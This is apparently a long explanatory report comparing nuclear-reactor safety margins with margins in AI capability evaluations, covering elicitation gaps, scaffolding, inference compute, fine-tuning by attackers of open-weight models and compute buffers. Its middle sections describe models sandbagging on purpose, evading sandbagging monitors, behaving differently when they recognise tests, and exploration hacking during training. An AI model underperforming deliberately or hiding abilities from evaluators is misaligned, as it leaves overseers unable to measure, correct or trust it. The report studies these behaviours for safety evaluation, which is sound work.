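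Even with perfect inputs, the calculated temperature would differ from the real one because the program simplifies the physics. Statisticians call this difference, the real value minus the calculated one, the model discrepancy. *Statistical Foundation for Decision Making in Nuclear Safety–Related Problems* (Sermer, Hoppe and colleagues, 2014) objects that the usual 95/95 methods assume simulated responses are identical to a real reactor's. It develops a method that treats real and calculated values as two separate populations. In the paper's examples, this method gave substantially larger safety margins than existing methods, so allowing for the discrepancy does not always reduce the calculated margin.

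Mendizábal Sanz asks whether regulators should therefore demand more than 95/95, and argues that the level can be adequate because other parts of the analysis are conservative. The regulator chooses accidents that are more severe than most others of their kind, and the analyst looks for the worst pipe break and the worst single equipment failure before any random sampling begins. Regulators also set the safety limit well short of the point where damage starts. The permitted 5% is thus the chance of exceeding a cautious limit in an unusually bad accident.

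### Validation, and three kinds of BEPU method

Developers routinely validate a program and its parts by comparing them with experiments. Mendizábal Sanz argues that they should also validate the whole method, including its assumptions and its treatment of uncertainty, and says the field seldom does this.

In his scheme, analysts simulate an experiment whose outcome is known, using random inputs as in a licensing calculation. His "degree of conservativeness" is the fraction of calculated values that are more severe than the measured one. Suppose the cladding in a test rig reached 1,500 °F. If about half the calculated temperatures are higher, the method is realistic. If nearly all are higher, it is conservative, even though it carries the BEPU label. If only a few are higher, it is anticonservative, because it usually makes the accident look milder than it was.

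An anticonservative method may still be acceptable. A plant passes when the calculated 95th percentile is below the safety limit, so the real temperature is safe if it is also below that percentile. That means at least 5% of the calculated values must be higher than the real one. In the rig example, a method with 8% of its results above 1,500 °F would meet this minimum, and one with 2% would not.

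If analysts have 95% confidence in the validation and 95% in the plant calculation, they can guarantee only 90% confidence that the real temperature is below the safety limit, because the two 5% chances of error can add up.

This guarantee also assumes that the method is at least as conservative for the plant as it was for the experiment. In the NRC's demonstration, the program's error about the emergency water reversed between the small rigs and full size, though in the safe direction. If it had reversed the other way, success in the small rigs would have been misleading. Mendizábal Sanz suggests adding penalties to the plant calculation that were not in the validation, but someone still has to judge how large to make them.

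### What worried the Spanish reviewers

Mendizábal and Pelayo reviewed BEPU methods for Spain's regulator, and much of their advice concerns the inputs. They say reviewers should check that operators have not underestimated the uncertainty on the dangerous side. When an operator has only a few measurements of an input, they recommend shifting the estimated distribution in the conservative direction. If the data are very scarce, the operator can use a fixed conservative value instead. Analysts often cut off the extremes of a distribution for practical reasons. Mendizábal and Pelayo accept this only if the part removed on the dangerous side is small enough.

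Sometimes the program crashes before finishing a run. Most such runs succeed after a change to a numerical setting, such as the time step. If some still fail, Mendizábal and Pelayo want the operator to inform the experts on the program, and would allow a replacement run only if those experts believe the fault is isolated. This caution is sensible because the inputs that crash a program could also be those that produce the worst accidents.

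Instead of using Wilks's method, some operators assume that the results follow a bell curve, which usually gives a lower tolerance limit. The standard statistical tests reject this assumption only if the data clearly contradict it, and a small sample may not reveal an unusually long tail. Mendizábal and Pelayo would let operators assume a bell curve only if they had strong evidence for it.

An operator who modifies the plant or finds an error in the program can repeat the analysis with the old seed or a new one. Each choice supports different statistical conclusions, so the regulator needs a policy on which seed to use.

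The plant's technical specifications set the range of conditions in which it may operate. A conservative analyst can test the edge of that range with a single calculation. Random sampling mostly tests conditions inside the range, so it does not show that the plant would be safe at the edge, where the operator is also allowed to run it. Testing the edge as well could take another full set of runs. In his 2024 book, Mendizábal Sanz recommends fixing these conditions at their permitted limits, or at least choosing distributions that give substantial probability to values near them.

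## Elicitation margins: does a measured score bound what a model can do?

An AI model's score depends partly on the people testing it, whereas a reactor program always gives the same answer for the same inputs. With a different prompt, better tools or a longer run, the same model may solve many more tasks. Elicitation means drawing out a model's best performance, by these means or by further training. The elicitation gap is the difference that remains between the measured score and that best performance, and an elicitation margin is an allowance that evaluators add to the score to cover it.

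Without an added margin, a measured score is a lower bound on what a model can do. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, point out that success on a task proves the ability, whereas failure may only mean that nobody found the right method. *Frontier Lag* (2026) makes a similar point about published research, arguing that a capability claim that omits the elicitation methods is "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

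Even the lower bound depends on correct grading. Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, made 225 automated attempts to get harmful instructions out of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. An AI judge counted 40% of them as successful, but one of the researchers read those responses and found no usable harmful content in any of them. The judge had often given credit for neatly structured refusals.

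### How far better elicitation has moved scores

Some of the largest gains have come from scaffolds, the software around a model that gives it tools and organizes its work. In an early test, CyberSecEval 2, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error. With a new scaffold, Project Naptime, the same model exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. Barnett and Thiergart use this case to show how badly evaluators can underestimate a model. Adding a margin of 50 percentage points to the original score would have given an upper bound of 55%, still below the 71% the model reached at the first attempt.

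The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute tracks how much scaffolding raises scores on SWE-bench, a test of software repair, by comparing the best model in a minimal scaffold with the best agent built by outside developers. The difference peaked in late 2024, when scaffolding raised the average success rate by almost 40%, and has since narrowed. The institute does not know whether scaffolds now matter less, scores are nearing their maximum, or scaffold developers have yet to catch up with the newest models. Elsewhere the effect is still large. Riegler and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment, AgentFlow, in which one model's pass rate on 89 tasks ranged from 20% to 80% depending on the scaffold.

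Some of this gain comes from the scaffold rather than the model. Riegler and colleagues combined a very small model with a pattern detector, a handmade collection of exploits and a program that checked for crashes. This pipeline found all nine weaknesses they had planted in a piece of software. Without the handmade parts, the model found none that the crash check could confirm. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), strong models wrote scaffolds for weaker ones, and on one benchmark the best scaffolds reduced the questions to a set of rules. An evaluator should care which component produced the gain, even though an attacker would not, because a gain from rules written for one test is weak evidence of the gain to expect on another.

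Fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower task, can also make up for a model's small size. The UK AI Security Institute found that small open-source models could rival larger, more expensive ones at persuasion after researchers fine-tuned them for it.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured the effect of more computing time under controlled conditions. They gave six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, five difficult tests. Each model attempted each task ten times. In each attempt it could use 5 to 30 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write), often far more than evaluators usually allow, and submit up to 999 answers. In half of the attempts, the model received feedback on whether each answer was right.

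| Test | Gain from a larger token budget (percentage points) | Gain from repeated submissions (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 6.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 17.3 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 14.4 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 14.2 |

These are averages over the six models. The budget column compares the experiment's budget with the largest one that developers or researchers typically publish, and the other column compares the best result with the first submission. The two gains overlap, so an evaluator can't add them. The FrontierMath figures come from only 12 problems.

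Even these budgets were not always large enough for scores to level off. In separate data on hacking challenges, all ten models were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. The team also kept its methods deliberately simple, so an attacker with a specialized scaffold could do better. Newer models generally got further with large budgets than older ones, so a test with a fixed, modest budget may underestimate each new generation by more than the last.

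Repeated submissions on Humanity's Last Exam added 25.2 points when the model received feedback on whether it was right, and 9.3 when it did not. This matters for choosing a margin because attackers differ in the feedback they get. A hacker usually finds out quickly whether an intrusion worked, while someone following a biological protocol may have to wait for a laboratory result. The experiment also counted an attempt as successful if any of its answers was correct, but a user who could not check the answers would not know which one to trust.

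### Clymer's argument for an upper bound

A developer who wants to show that a model is safe needs to know the most it could do. Clymer's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, published by the AI safety group Redwood Research, describes a four-step test for this. The developer first specifies a risk metric, such as the number of backdoors (hidden security holes) that a model inserts into the company's code during a deployment. Researchers then build a proxy task that resembles the dangerous activity, such as programming problems in which the model tries to insert backdoors despite the company's monitoring. Next, a red team, whose members play the attacker, elicits the model's best attempts. Finally, the researchers extrapolate from those results to a cautious estimate of how many backdoors could appear in real use.

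Elicitation is only the third step, and good elicitation cannot make up for a bad proxy. If the programming problems are harder than the company's real code, or leave out an easy way past the monitoring, the final estimate will be too low. Barnett and Thiergart also object that real conditions may allow approaches the evaluators did not test.

Clymer separates two things that elicitation may have to bound. The first is what people could do with the model by prompting it, building a scaffold or fine-tuning it. Here the red team stands in for the attackers, and the bound holds if the team is at least as capable as they are. Clymer's example is a team of 100 full-time contractors, who would probably be more numerous and more skilled than the lone terrorists likely to try to misuse the model. The red team can also adopt better methods as outside researchers publish them.

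Barnett and Thiergart accept this reasoning in principle, since evaluators can have advantages that attackers lack, such as a version of the model without safety training. But they think current evaluations very probably miss important routes of attack or fail to draw out the model's full ability. They also doubt that evaluators could match a hostile state, and the evaluators' advantage largely disappears if someone steals the model or the developer publishes it. The results on computing time suggest that a skilled red team that stops at the usual token budget could also get less from a model than a mediocre attacker willing to pay for ten times as many tokens.

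Evaluators also need to bound what the model might do unprompted, which is harder because a model may behave differently in a test and in use. The simplest method is to prompt a "helpful-only" model, which the developer has trained to follow instructions without refusing. Clymer argues that this training removes any tendency to underperform across many tasks, such as a general aversion to harmful requests. The training may not remove sandbagging, because a model could underperform only on the few tasks that matter most, including the evaluation itself.

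The developer must therefore show that sandbagging is unlikely. A developer who can't show this can fine-tune the model on the dangerous task, but must then defend the premises that a model that sandbags in the test would also sandbag on the training examples, and that training removes sandbagging when it occurs on those examples.

### Is sandbagging unlikely?

Clymer suggests looking for three kinds of evidence that a model is not sandbagging. The model may be unable to work out how to sandbag, its scores may continue the trend of earlier models, or it may do well on easy tasks and badly on hard ones, as expected of an honest model. When Clymer wrote, models seemed barely capable of the reasoning that sandbagging requires, so a developer could reasonably have relied on the first kind of evidence.

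Developers can no longer assume that a measured score bounds what a model can do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that Astra could strategically underperform when instructed to, without alerting monitors built to detect sandbagging. A natural-looking pattern of scores is not much reassurance either. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) trained models to imitate the answers of a weaker model, and investigators who read the transcripts could not tell which models were doing this.

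There is still little sign that models sandbag unprompted. The UK AI Security Institute used an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 transcripts from its past tests and found no model openly reasoning about underperforming on purpose. In a few cases, models noticed they were being tested and acted differently. The search covered models older than Astra and could only find what a model wrote down. Astra's written reasoning is shorter than its predecessor's and more often leaves out evidence of misbehavior, so the same search would be less informative for Astra.

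Models also recognize tests more often, or at least mention it more often. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested Astra for deception and sabotage before its release. Astra's reasoning expressed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at its maximum setting. The rate for GPT-5.5 at the same high setting was 27.7%. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehavior in these tests were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction. This awareness matters for capability tests because a model must be able to recognize tests to sandbag only in them, though awareness is not itself sandbagging and Apollo was not measuring dangerous capabilities.

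### How well training removes underperformance

Taylor and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic, used a game to test whether evaluators can detect sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. A red team prepared five models, two of which it had trained to underperform on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The password let the researchers check what the models could really do. A blue team then spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internal activity to work out which ones were sandbagging. It classified one of the five correctly, missing one of the sandbagging models and wrongly flagging the three that weren't.

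In a second phase the blue team could also train the models, and it still got only two of five right. Training on a single correct demonstration of the test task restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. But the same training sometimes improved the honest models too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. This is a serious problem for an investigator looking for deception. It matters less to an evaluator who wants an upper bound, because any ability the model gains from the training makes the estimate more conservative.

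The demonstration had to come from a task on which the models were sandbagging. Training on other tasks did not help, and neither did training the models not to refuse. This bears directly on Clymer's first premise. Clymer imagines a developer who has ten dangerous tasks, trains on five and tests on the other five. If a model sandbags only on collusion with other AI systems, and that task is in the test half, the training does not address the sandbagging.

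Later work has found methods that need fewer resources. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, identify a direction in a model's internal activity that distinguishes honest answers from sandbagged ones, and set the activity along that direction close to its honest value. In eleven password-locked models, this recovered 94% to 101% of the difference between the sandbagged and honest scores, about as much as fine-tuning. It needed as few as two to five pairs of examples. A direction they found with school science questions also recovered hidden knowledge about hazardous subjects, so this method can carry over between subjects, unlike the training in the auditing game. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reports that disabling selected internal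 components also recovers suppressed abilities.

Researchers had deliberately made all these models underperform. Taylor and colleagues warn that such models may be easier to restore than one that developed the behavior by itself. Clymer is more optimistic, arguing that "do not sandbag" is a simple change for training to make, whatever caused the sandbagging, and that success on a few varied examples would be fairly strong evidence that the training works. Le and colleagues' results offer some support, since their method also worked on sandbagging caused by reinforcement learning. However, they had to adjust a different direction for sandbagging caused by prompts, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and an evaluator facing sandbagging that arose naturally would not know which direction to use.

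The second premise also requires a training signal that rewards better performance, which is harder to provide as models improve. Someone has to be able to demonstrate the task or recognize a good answer. Barnett and Thiergart note that nobody can write demonstrations of a kind of security flaw that humans have not discovered. Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations because it lets the model try things and rewards what works. According to *Exploration Hacking* (2026), leading developers already use it to elicit dangerous capabilities before release. But a model could engage in exploration hacking, where it avoids trying the strategies that would succeed so that training never reinforces them. Clymer thinks people could often prevent this by telling the model which strategy to try, provided they can think of it themselves.

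### Can a test give an upper bound at all?

Barnett and Thiergart say that a measured score cannot bound what a model can do, at least while evaluators judge capability from observed behavior. Evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have elicited a model's best performance, and later training or scaffolding may let the model succeed where it failed before. They add that a model that narrowly fails every part of a dangerous task might learn the missing parts while working on it.

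This is hard to dispute as a point of logic, but Clymer claims that a score is an upper bound only if each premise holds, and calls the effectiveness of elicitation "a messy empirical question". The two positions are close on misuse by people. Barnett and Thiergart say that evaluators need only consider what humans can elicit, and Clymer requires the red team to be better at elicitation than the attackers. They disagree mainly about a model acting on its own, and here the evidence favors caution. The experiments show that training can remove sandbagging that researchers have put there, but not how to recognize sandbagging that arises naturally or how to elicit an ability that no human can demonstrate.

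OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) treats any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in real use. This is despite OpenAI's attempt to approximate the most that attackers could extract, using its highest settings, the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that rarely refuses. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) confirmed that the framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

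AI Lab Watch's critical commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that evaluations give a lower bound, whereas "the whole point is to upper-bound capabilities". Because the measured score is a lower bound, a developer should add a margin to it before comparing it with the threshold. OpenAI says that it incorporates the uncertainty into its assessments, but the framework does not explain how large the margin is or how to calculate it.

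### Setting the margin

The simplest margin is a fixed allowance, for example 10 points on every test. Outsiders can check that the developer applied it, and nobody can adjust it after seeing an inconvenient result. But the right size varies too much for one number to work. In the experiment by McFadyen and colleagues, repeated submissions alone added more than 10 points on four of the five tests, while a larger token budget added almost nothing on two of them. A fixed percentage would be little better, since repeated submissions multiplied the score by 1.11 on FrontierMath and by 1.71 on Humanity's Last Exam.

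A developer could instead forecast how much elicitation will improve while the model is in use. Clymer recommends either this or repeating the evaluation as methods advance, because no red team can substitute for the whole research community. Repetition works only while the model stays on the developer's own servers, where the company can still restrict it. Once outsiders have a copy, the developer must rely on the forecast alone, and the record so far is not encouraging. A score of 5% gave little reason to predict 71%, and anyone who projected the scaffolding gains of late 2024 forward would have missed the narrowing that followed.

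The third option, which comes closest to what reactor analysts do, is to measure the gains on many models and use their distribution. The earlier hypothetical model solved 40 of 100 tasks, and the threshold was 60. Suppose that gains from a larger token budget follow a bell curve and that the spreads in the table are standard deviations. If the test resembles Humanity's Last Exam, a margin that covers 95% of models is 11.9 + 1.645 × 10.4, or about 29 points, and the adjusted score is 69. If it resembles SWE-Bench Pro, the margin is less than one point and the adjusted score stays below 41. The verdict therefore depends on an expert's judgment of which existing test the new one most resembles.

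Six models are also too few. By the reasoning behind the 59-run rule, the largest of six randomly drawn gains has only about a 26% chance of reaching the true 95th percentile, and these six models were successive products of two companies rather than random draws. Gains measured on older models may also overstate or understate the gains on newer ones. Newer models made better use of large budgets, but in *AI4AI at Test-Time* scaffolding helped the weaker of two models more.

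Sandbagging would fall outside any distribution of ordinary elicitation gains, because a model that underperforms deliberately could make the gap between its score and its capability any size. For a model that is able and inclined to sandbag, OpenAI proposes either elicitation that overcomes the problem or a conservative upper bound on what the model would have scored without sandbagging. Elicitation is more promising, since it is unclear where the evidence for such a bound would come from.

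In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues reviewed twelve developers' policies for the nonprofit SaferAI. They argued that thresholds should include safety margins because dangerous capabilities could arise unexpectedly. OpenAI publishes no number for its elicitation margin, and it is unclear whether any other developer does. OpenAI does correct some test results for refusals, a known cause of underperformance. In tests of GPT-6 Astra, it counted refusals as successes. This gives a cautious score for the questions the model declined to answer but makes no allowance for those it tried and got wrong.

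## Assuming that attackers will fine-tune the model

An attacker who can retrain a model may get more capability out of it than its developer did in testing. They can remove its refusals and then train it to do better on the questions it got wrong. Some developers allow for this by assuming that the attacker already has the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behavior) and will do both. Evaluators then retrain the model in the same way and compare its scores with the threshold.

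### When attackers can get the weights

For an open-weight model, the first part of the assumption is true because anyone can download the weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) sets out a policy by the safety organization Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI. It argues that a developer can assess a closed model as it will run, with its filters and monitoring, but must assess an open one by the most that a well-resourced group could extract from it.

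The weights of a closed model stay on the developer's servers, so an attacker has to steal them before fine-tuning the model. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes five tiers of thief defined by the RAND Corporation, from amateurs up to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. A second-tier thief is one skilled person with a few weeks and up to $10,000. In a policy that Zhang quotes, Google DeepMind judges that the people a model would help most with weapons of mass destruction are unlikely to pose a substantial theft threat even at the third tier, which covers criminal syndicates and insiders. Assuming that attackers will fine-tune a closed model therefore means assuming that a capable group will steal the weights and then either carry out the attack itself or leak them to others. An evaluator who doesn't account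 for these steps adds a large, unstated margin to the risk estimate.

As a middle case, some developers let customers fine-tune a closed model through an online service. Tse and colleagues note that this fine-tuning can override the model's refusals. But the developer can still watch what customers do and cut them off. If there is no such service and the weights are secure, the assumption does not apply, and attackers have to work with prompts.

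To account for attackers who remove a model's refusals, evaluators can test a helpful-only version, which does not refuse. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) used a helpful-only version of OpenAI's closed o3 model as an upper estimate of what someone could obtain by tricking o3 past its refusals or by splitting a harmful request into harmless parts. This estimate is conservative for a closed model, because such tricks rarely work on every request. For an open model, it is close to a best estimate. People have already published "uncensored" versions of many open models, so a user may not need to remove the refusals.

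### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned it to be as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity. They left out AI self-improvement, the third category in OpenAI's framework, because the model was far from the threshold for that category and they doubted that a little more training would change this.

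OpenAI assumed an attacker with technical expertise, strong training infrastructure, the ability to collect data on the harmful task, and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but who could not have built gpt-oss from scratch. To simulate this attacker, the team used OpenAI's own most effective training methods. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the original training took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 processors. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, that would cost about $4 million, also a seven-figure sum, so the assumption that the attacker could not have built the model limits their expertise more than their money.

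The team compared the result with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and with o3, which OpenAI had placed below its "High" threshold in both fields. In biology, a model reaches High if it meaningfully helps novices create known biological threats.

| Biology test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Long answers on planning an attack | Above | Below |
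| Tacit laboratory knowledge | Above the 80th-percentile expert, below the experts' consensus | One point above |
| ProtocolQA (errors in published lab protocols) | Below | Below |
| TroubleshootingBench (errors in unpublished protocols) | Below the 80th-percentile expert | Below |

The released version scored zero on the first test because it refused to answer. Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and using a web browser. Neither helped in cybersecurity, because the original model had never refused the hacking tests and the web rarely contained anything useful for solving them. After training on 264 hacking challenges, the model improved only slightly on professional-level ones, within the margin of error, and still scored below o3. No model completed an attack in any of the five simulated computer networks without hints.

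The team also estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker searching public code for flaws could perhaps make that many attempts, but one trying to stay hidden on a live network probably could not. So the same score can imply different risks for different attackers.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either field. The company also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. At first it compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1, which the fine-tuned version generally beat. But Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out during the assessment and were competitive with the fine-tuned version, so OpenAI decided that the release would not be a significant advance and published the weights. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that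 the release might add a small amount of new biological capability.

This comparison was conservative in one respect, because the team did not fine-tune the other open models and so underestimated what attackers could already do with them. But the conclusion also depended on what competitors released that summer. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases, none of them a clear improvement, could together bring open models to High, so they want developers to consider the absolute level of risk as well.

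### What the reviewers objected to

OpenAI asked METR, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review the method. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers considered most urgent. It declined a proposal to estimate what an attacker could do by using a closed model and switching to gpt-oss only when the closed model refused. OpenAI thought this would reveal little, because closed models rarely refused the harmless questions that made up most of the tests.

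METR's (2025) main objection was that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for classifying a model as High. OpenAI told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but did not share them. The lack of published criteria matters because o3, which served as the example of a model below the High threshold, had already beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests. The exception was ProtocolQA, so the classification depended heavily on that one test.

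The review was also narrow, because recommendations had to be feasible within 14 business days and OpenAI did not ask METR whether to release the model. METR points out that the study excludes anyone with more resources than its assumed attacker. For example, it would not cover a biology start-up that heavily retrained gpt-oss for its own work and published the result for others to build on.

Despite its title, the study gives a conservative estimate for one specified attacker, not a worst case. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may not have reached the model's maximum capability, because their training data were limited, their scaffolds were simple, and they did not try restoring the hazardous biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out. They assumed a more skilled attacker than most real ones, which tends to make the estimate too high, but a determined group might have found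 better methods, which would make it too low. The published confidence intervals cover only chance variation in the scores, so they do not show which error is larger.

### How much refusals hide

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured the effect of removing refusals across models of different sizes. The team, from FAR.AI, tested five Llama-3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and five Qwen-2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion. Its measure of effective dangerous capability is a product:

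effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

Accuracy is the share of correct answers on a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to weapons and hacking. Compliance is the share of openly dangerous requests that the model answers instead of refusing. The "safety gap" is the difference in the product of accuracy and compliance before and after removing the safeguards.

In the Llama family, accuracy on the biology questions rose from about 55% for the smallest model to 85% for the largest, and removing safeguards barely changed it. Compliance was typically below 5% in the original models and rose to as much as 95% once the safeguards were removed. A model with 85% accuracy has an effective capability of 0.03 if it complies with 4% of requests and 0.81 if it complies with 95%. At 95% compliance, a model with 55% accuracy would have an effective capability of 0.52. Nearly all the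 original Llama models scored below 0.05 regardless of size, so an evaluator who tested only the released versions would not have seen the danger growing. The gap in effective capability between the original and modified models widened with size in both families.

Dombrowski and colleagues call their measure an imperfect proxy. The knowledge questions are harmless, so the measure may be too high if models are worse at answering dangerous ones. They studied only two model families, neither of which had safeguards designed to resist tampering. One of their two methods of removing safeguards, but not the other, made answers to ordinary questions noticeably worse, and the multiple-choice scores did not reveal this. The measure also gives credit for guessing, so a model that picked at random among four options and never refused would score 0.25. Correcting for this would make the score rise more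 steeply with model size.

The toolkit tests the knowledge a model already has, whereas OpenAI also tried to train new skills into gpt-oss. Together, the two studies suggest that evaluators should assume attackers will remove refusals from any open release, because doing so takes few resources and makes a large difference. Training for a harmful task takes many resources, and it added little to gpt-oss, which had already been trained extensively. Evaluators therefore need to estimate how likely attackers are to do this training and how much they would gain from it.

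### Newer open-weight models

It is unclear whether the developers of the strongest open-weight models of late 2026 have run a test like OpenAI's. Amazon (2026) announced its Ergo model on December 1 with comparisons on coding and agent benchmarks. Governments test some open models themselves. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes a measure of how well the model turns a known software flaw into a working attack.

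Other developers have changed the model or how they released it. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot removed cyber-related data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro because it did not want to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Z.AI let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 first, then opened wider access through its own service, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

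Tse and colleagues consider data filtering one of the most durable safeguards, since models that never learned hazardous material resist malicious fine-tuning much better than models patched afterwards. In the gpt-oss study, OpenAI had roughly halved several biology datasets, yet the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, which had no such reduction. The findings do not conflict, because about half of the data in those datasets remained. But a developer that relies on missing data still needs a fine-tuning test to find out how much of the missing knowledge an attacker could restore.

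### Estimating who would do it

A realistic estimate is based on a population of attackers instead of a single capable one. Tse and colleagues divide this population into ordinary users, who run what others have made; skilled developers with one machine and public tools; professional teams that can retrain a whole model; and well-resourced groups comparable to an AI developer. Zhang proposes describing attackers by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organization, infrastructure, money and time.

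Developers' policies are rarely this specific. Zhang reviewed twelve of them and found that the start-up Magic describes the attacker as a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing, while others write only "low-skilled" or "well-resourced". Cohere, Naver and Nvidia describe no attacker. Most of the detailed descriptions come from companies with closed models, although developers of open models need them more.

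For each group, an evaluator would estimate the number of attempts and how much the model raises each attempt's chance of success. The following figures are invented to show the calculation.

| Group | Attempts per year | Added chance of success, working alone | Added chance if a professional team publishes its version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-resourced groups | 0.1 | 5% | 5% |
| Professional teams | 1 | 3% | 3% |
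| Novices | 10 | 0.01% | 0.5% |
| Expected extra successes per year | | 0.036 | 0.085 |

Professional teams account for most of the risk if everyone works alone. If one team publishes its retrained model, the total risk more than doubles and novices become the largest source. Because one group's work can help another, an evaluator who considered only what each group could do with its own skills would underestimate the total risk. Tse and colleagues make the same point about unsafe versions that a capable team releases for others to download.

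A model's size also limits who can use it. gpt-oss-120b runs on a single processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with about 3 trillion parameters, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, would need about 20 such processors if stored as compactly. An unskilled attacker would probably have to rent them or find someone willing to host the dangerous version.

Nobody has good data for most of these entries. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) proposes that a reviewer name the populations a release affects, list what each could use instead, and estimate how much capability the model adds and how much of that leads to harm. It finds that six of the quantities its model needs have not been measured. A realistic estimate would therefore have a wide range and rely heavily on expert judgment, but it would at least show which judgments matter. In the invented example, an evaluator would learn more by studying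 how often people publish dangerous versions than by refining the estimate for well-resourced groups.

### A release that nobody can undo

An advocate of the worst-case assumption can reply that evaluators should study future attackers rather than today's. A developer that finds it has underestimated a closed model can add safeguards or withdraw access. But once people have downloaded an open model, its weights remain available to anyone who later has more money, better data or better methods. If evidence of serious danger emerges after an open release, Tse and colleagues can recommend only defenses elsewhere in society, such as screening synthetic DNA orders.

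Later methods can make a large difference without changing the weights. Riegler and colleagues report that, in another part of the AgentFlow scaffold experiment, an open-weight model with an optimized scaffold found ten previously unknown flaws in a widely used web browser, all of which the browser's maker confirmed. The project used 192 processors for seven days, or about 32,000 processor-hours, which would cost about $65,000 at the $2 an hour assumed earlier. This is far below the budget of OpenAI's imagined attacker.

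The reply is right that an evaluator should not judge an open release by what attackers can do on release day, but the evaluator need not assume the most capable attacker who will ever exist. Someone who attacks several years from now will probably use a newer open model, and defenders will have had time to improve. The most important period is when the released model is among the best an attacker can get, and the evaluator can try to forecast how skills, costs and scaffolds will change during it. But developers cannot use newer models as a general excuse, because each could then point to the next release while the total risk kept rising.

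An underestimate also does more harm when a release can't be undone. A developer therefore needs stronger evidence before an open release than before a closed one. Tse and colleagues recommend a lower threshold for open models than for closed ones, based on the model's capability as released. If nobody has tested a fine-tuned version, this is a reasonable substitute. If evaluators have, applying the lower threshold to the fine-tuned score would allow for some of the same attackers twice.

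## Compute and time buffers between evaluations

An evaluation describes a model as it was on the day of the test. The developer may then train the model further, and users will find better prompts, tools and fine-tuning methods. The developer is also working on the next model, which its staff may use for months before the public can. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed data on three unreleased models from August, September and November. According to a Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model, on overall capability.

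A developer therefore has to ask whether a model that is below a threshold today could cross it before the next test. It can test more often or require a wider gap between the model and the threshold. A compute buffer is such a gap, measured in effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), a K-fold increase in effective compute means that the pretrained model has improved as much as it would have from training the baseline model with K times the computation. A developer that triples its training computation and makes its algorithms three times as efficient raises effective compute ninefold.

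### Anthropic's rules from 2023 to 2026

In its first policy, Anthropic (2023) promised to pause training before a model's capabilities outgrew the company's security measures. It counted a model as dangerous if it already had a listed capability or could gain one through fine-tuning, tools and prompting that cost less than 1% of the total training cost. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the original testing interval was three months and the original buffer was sixfold, so a model that passed should have needed about six times as much effective compute to reach the threshold.

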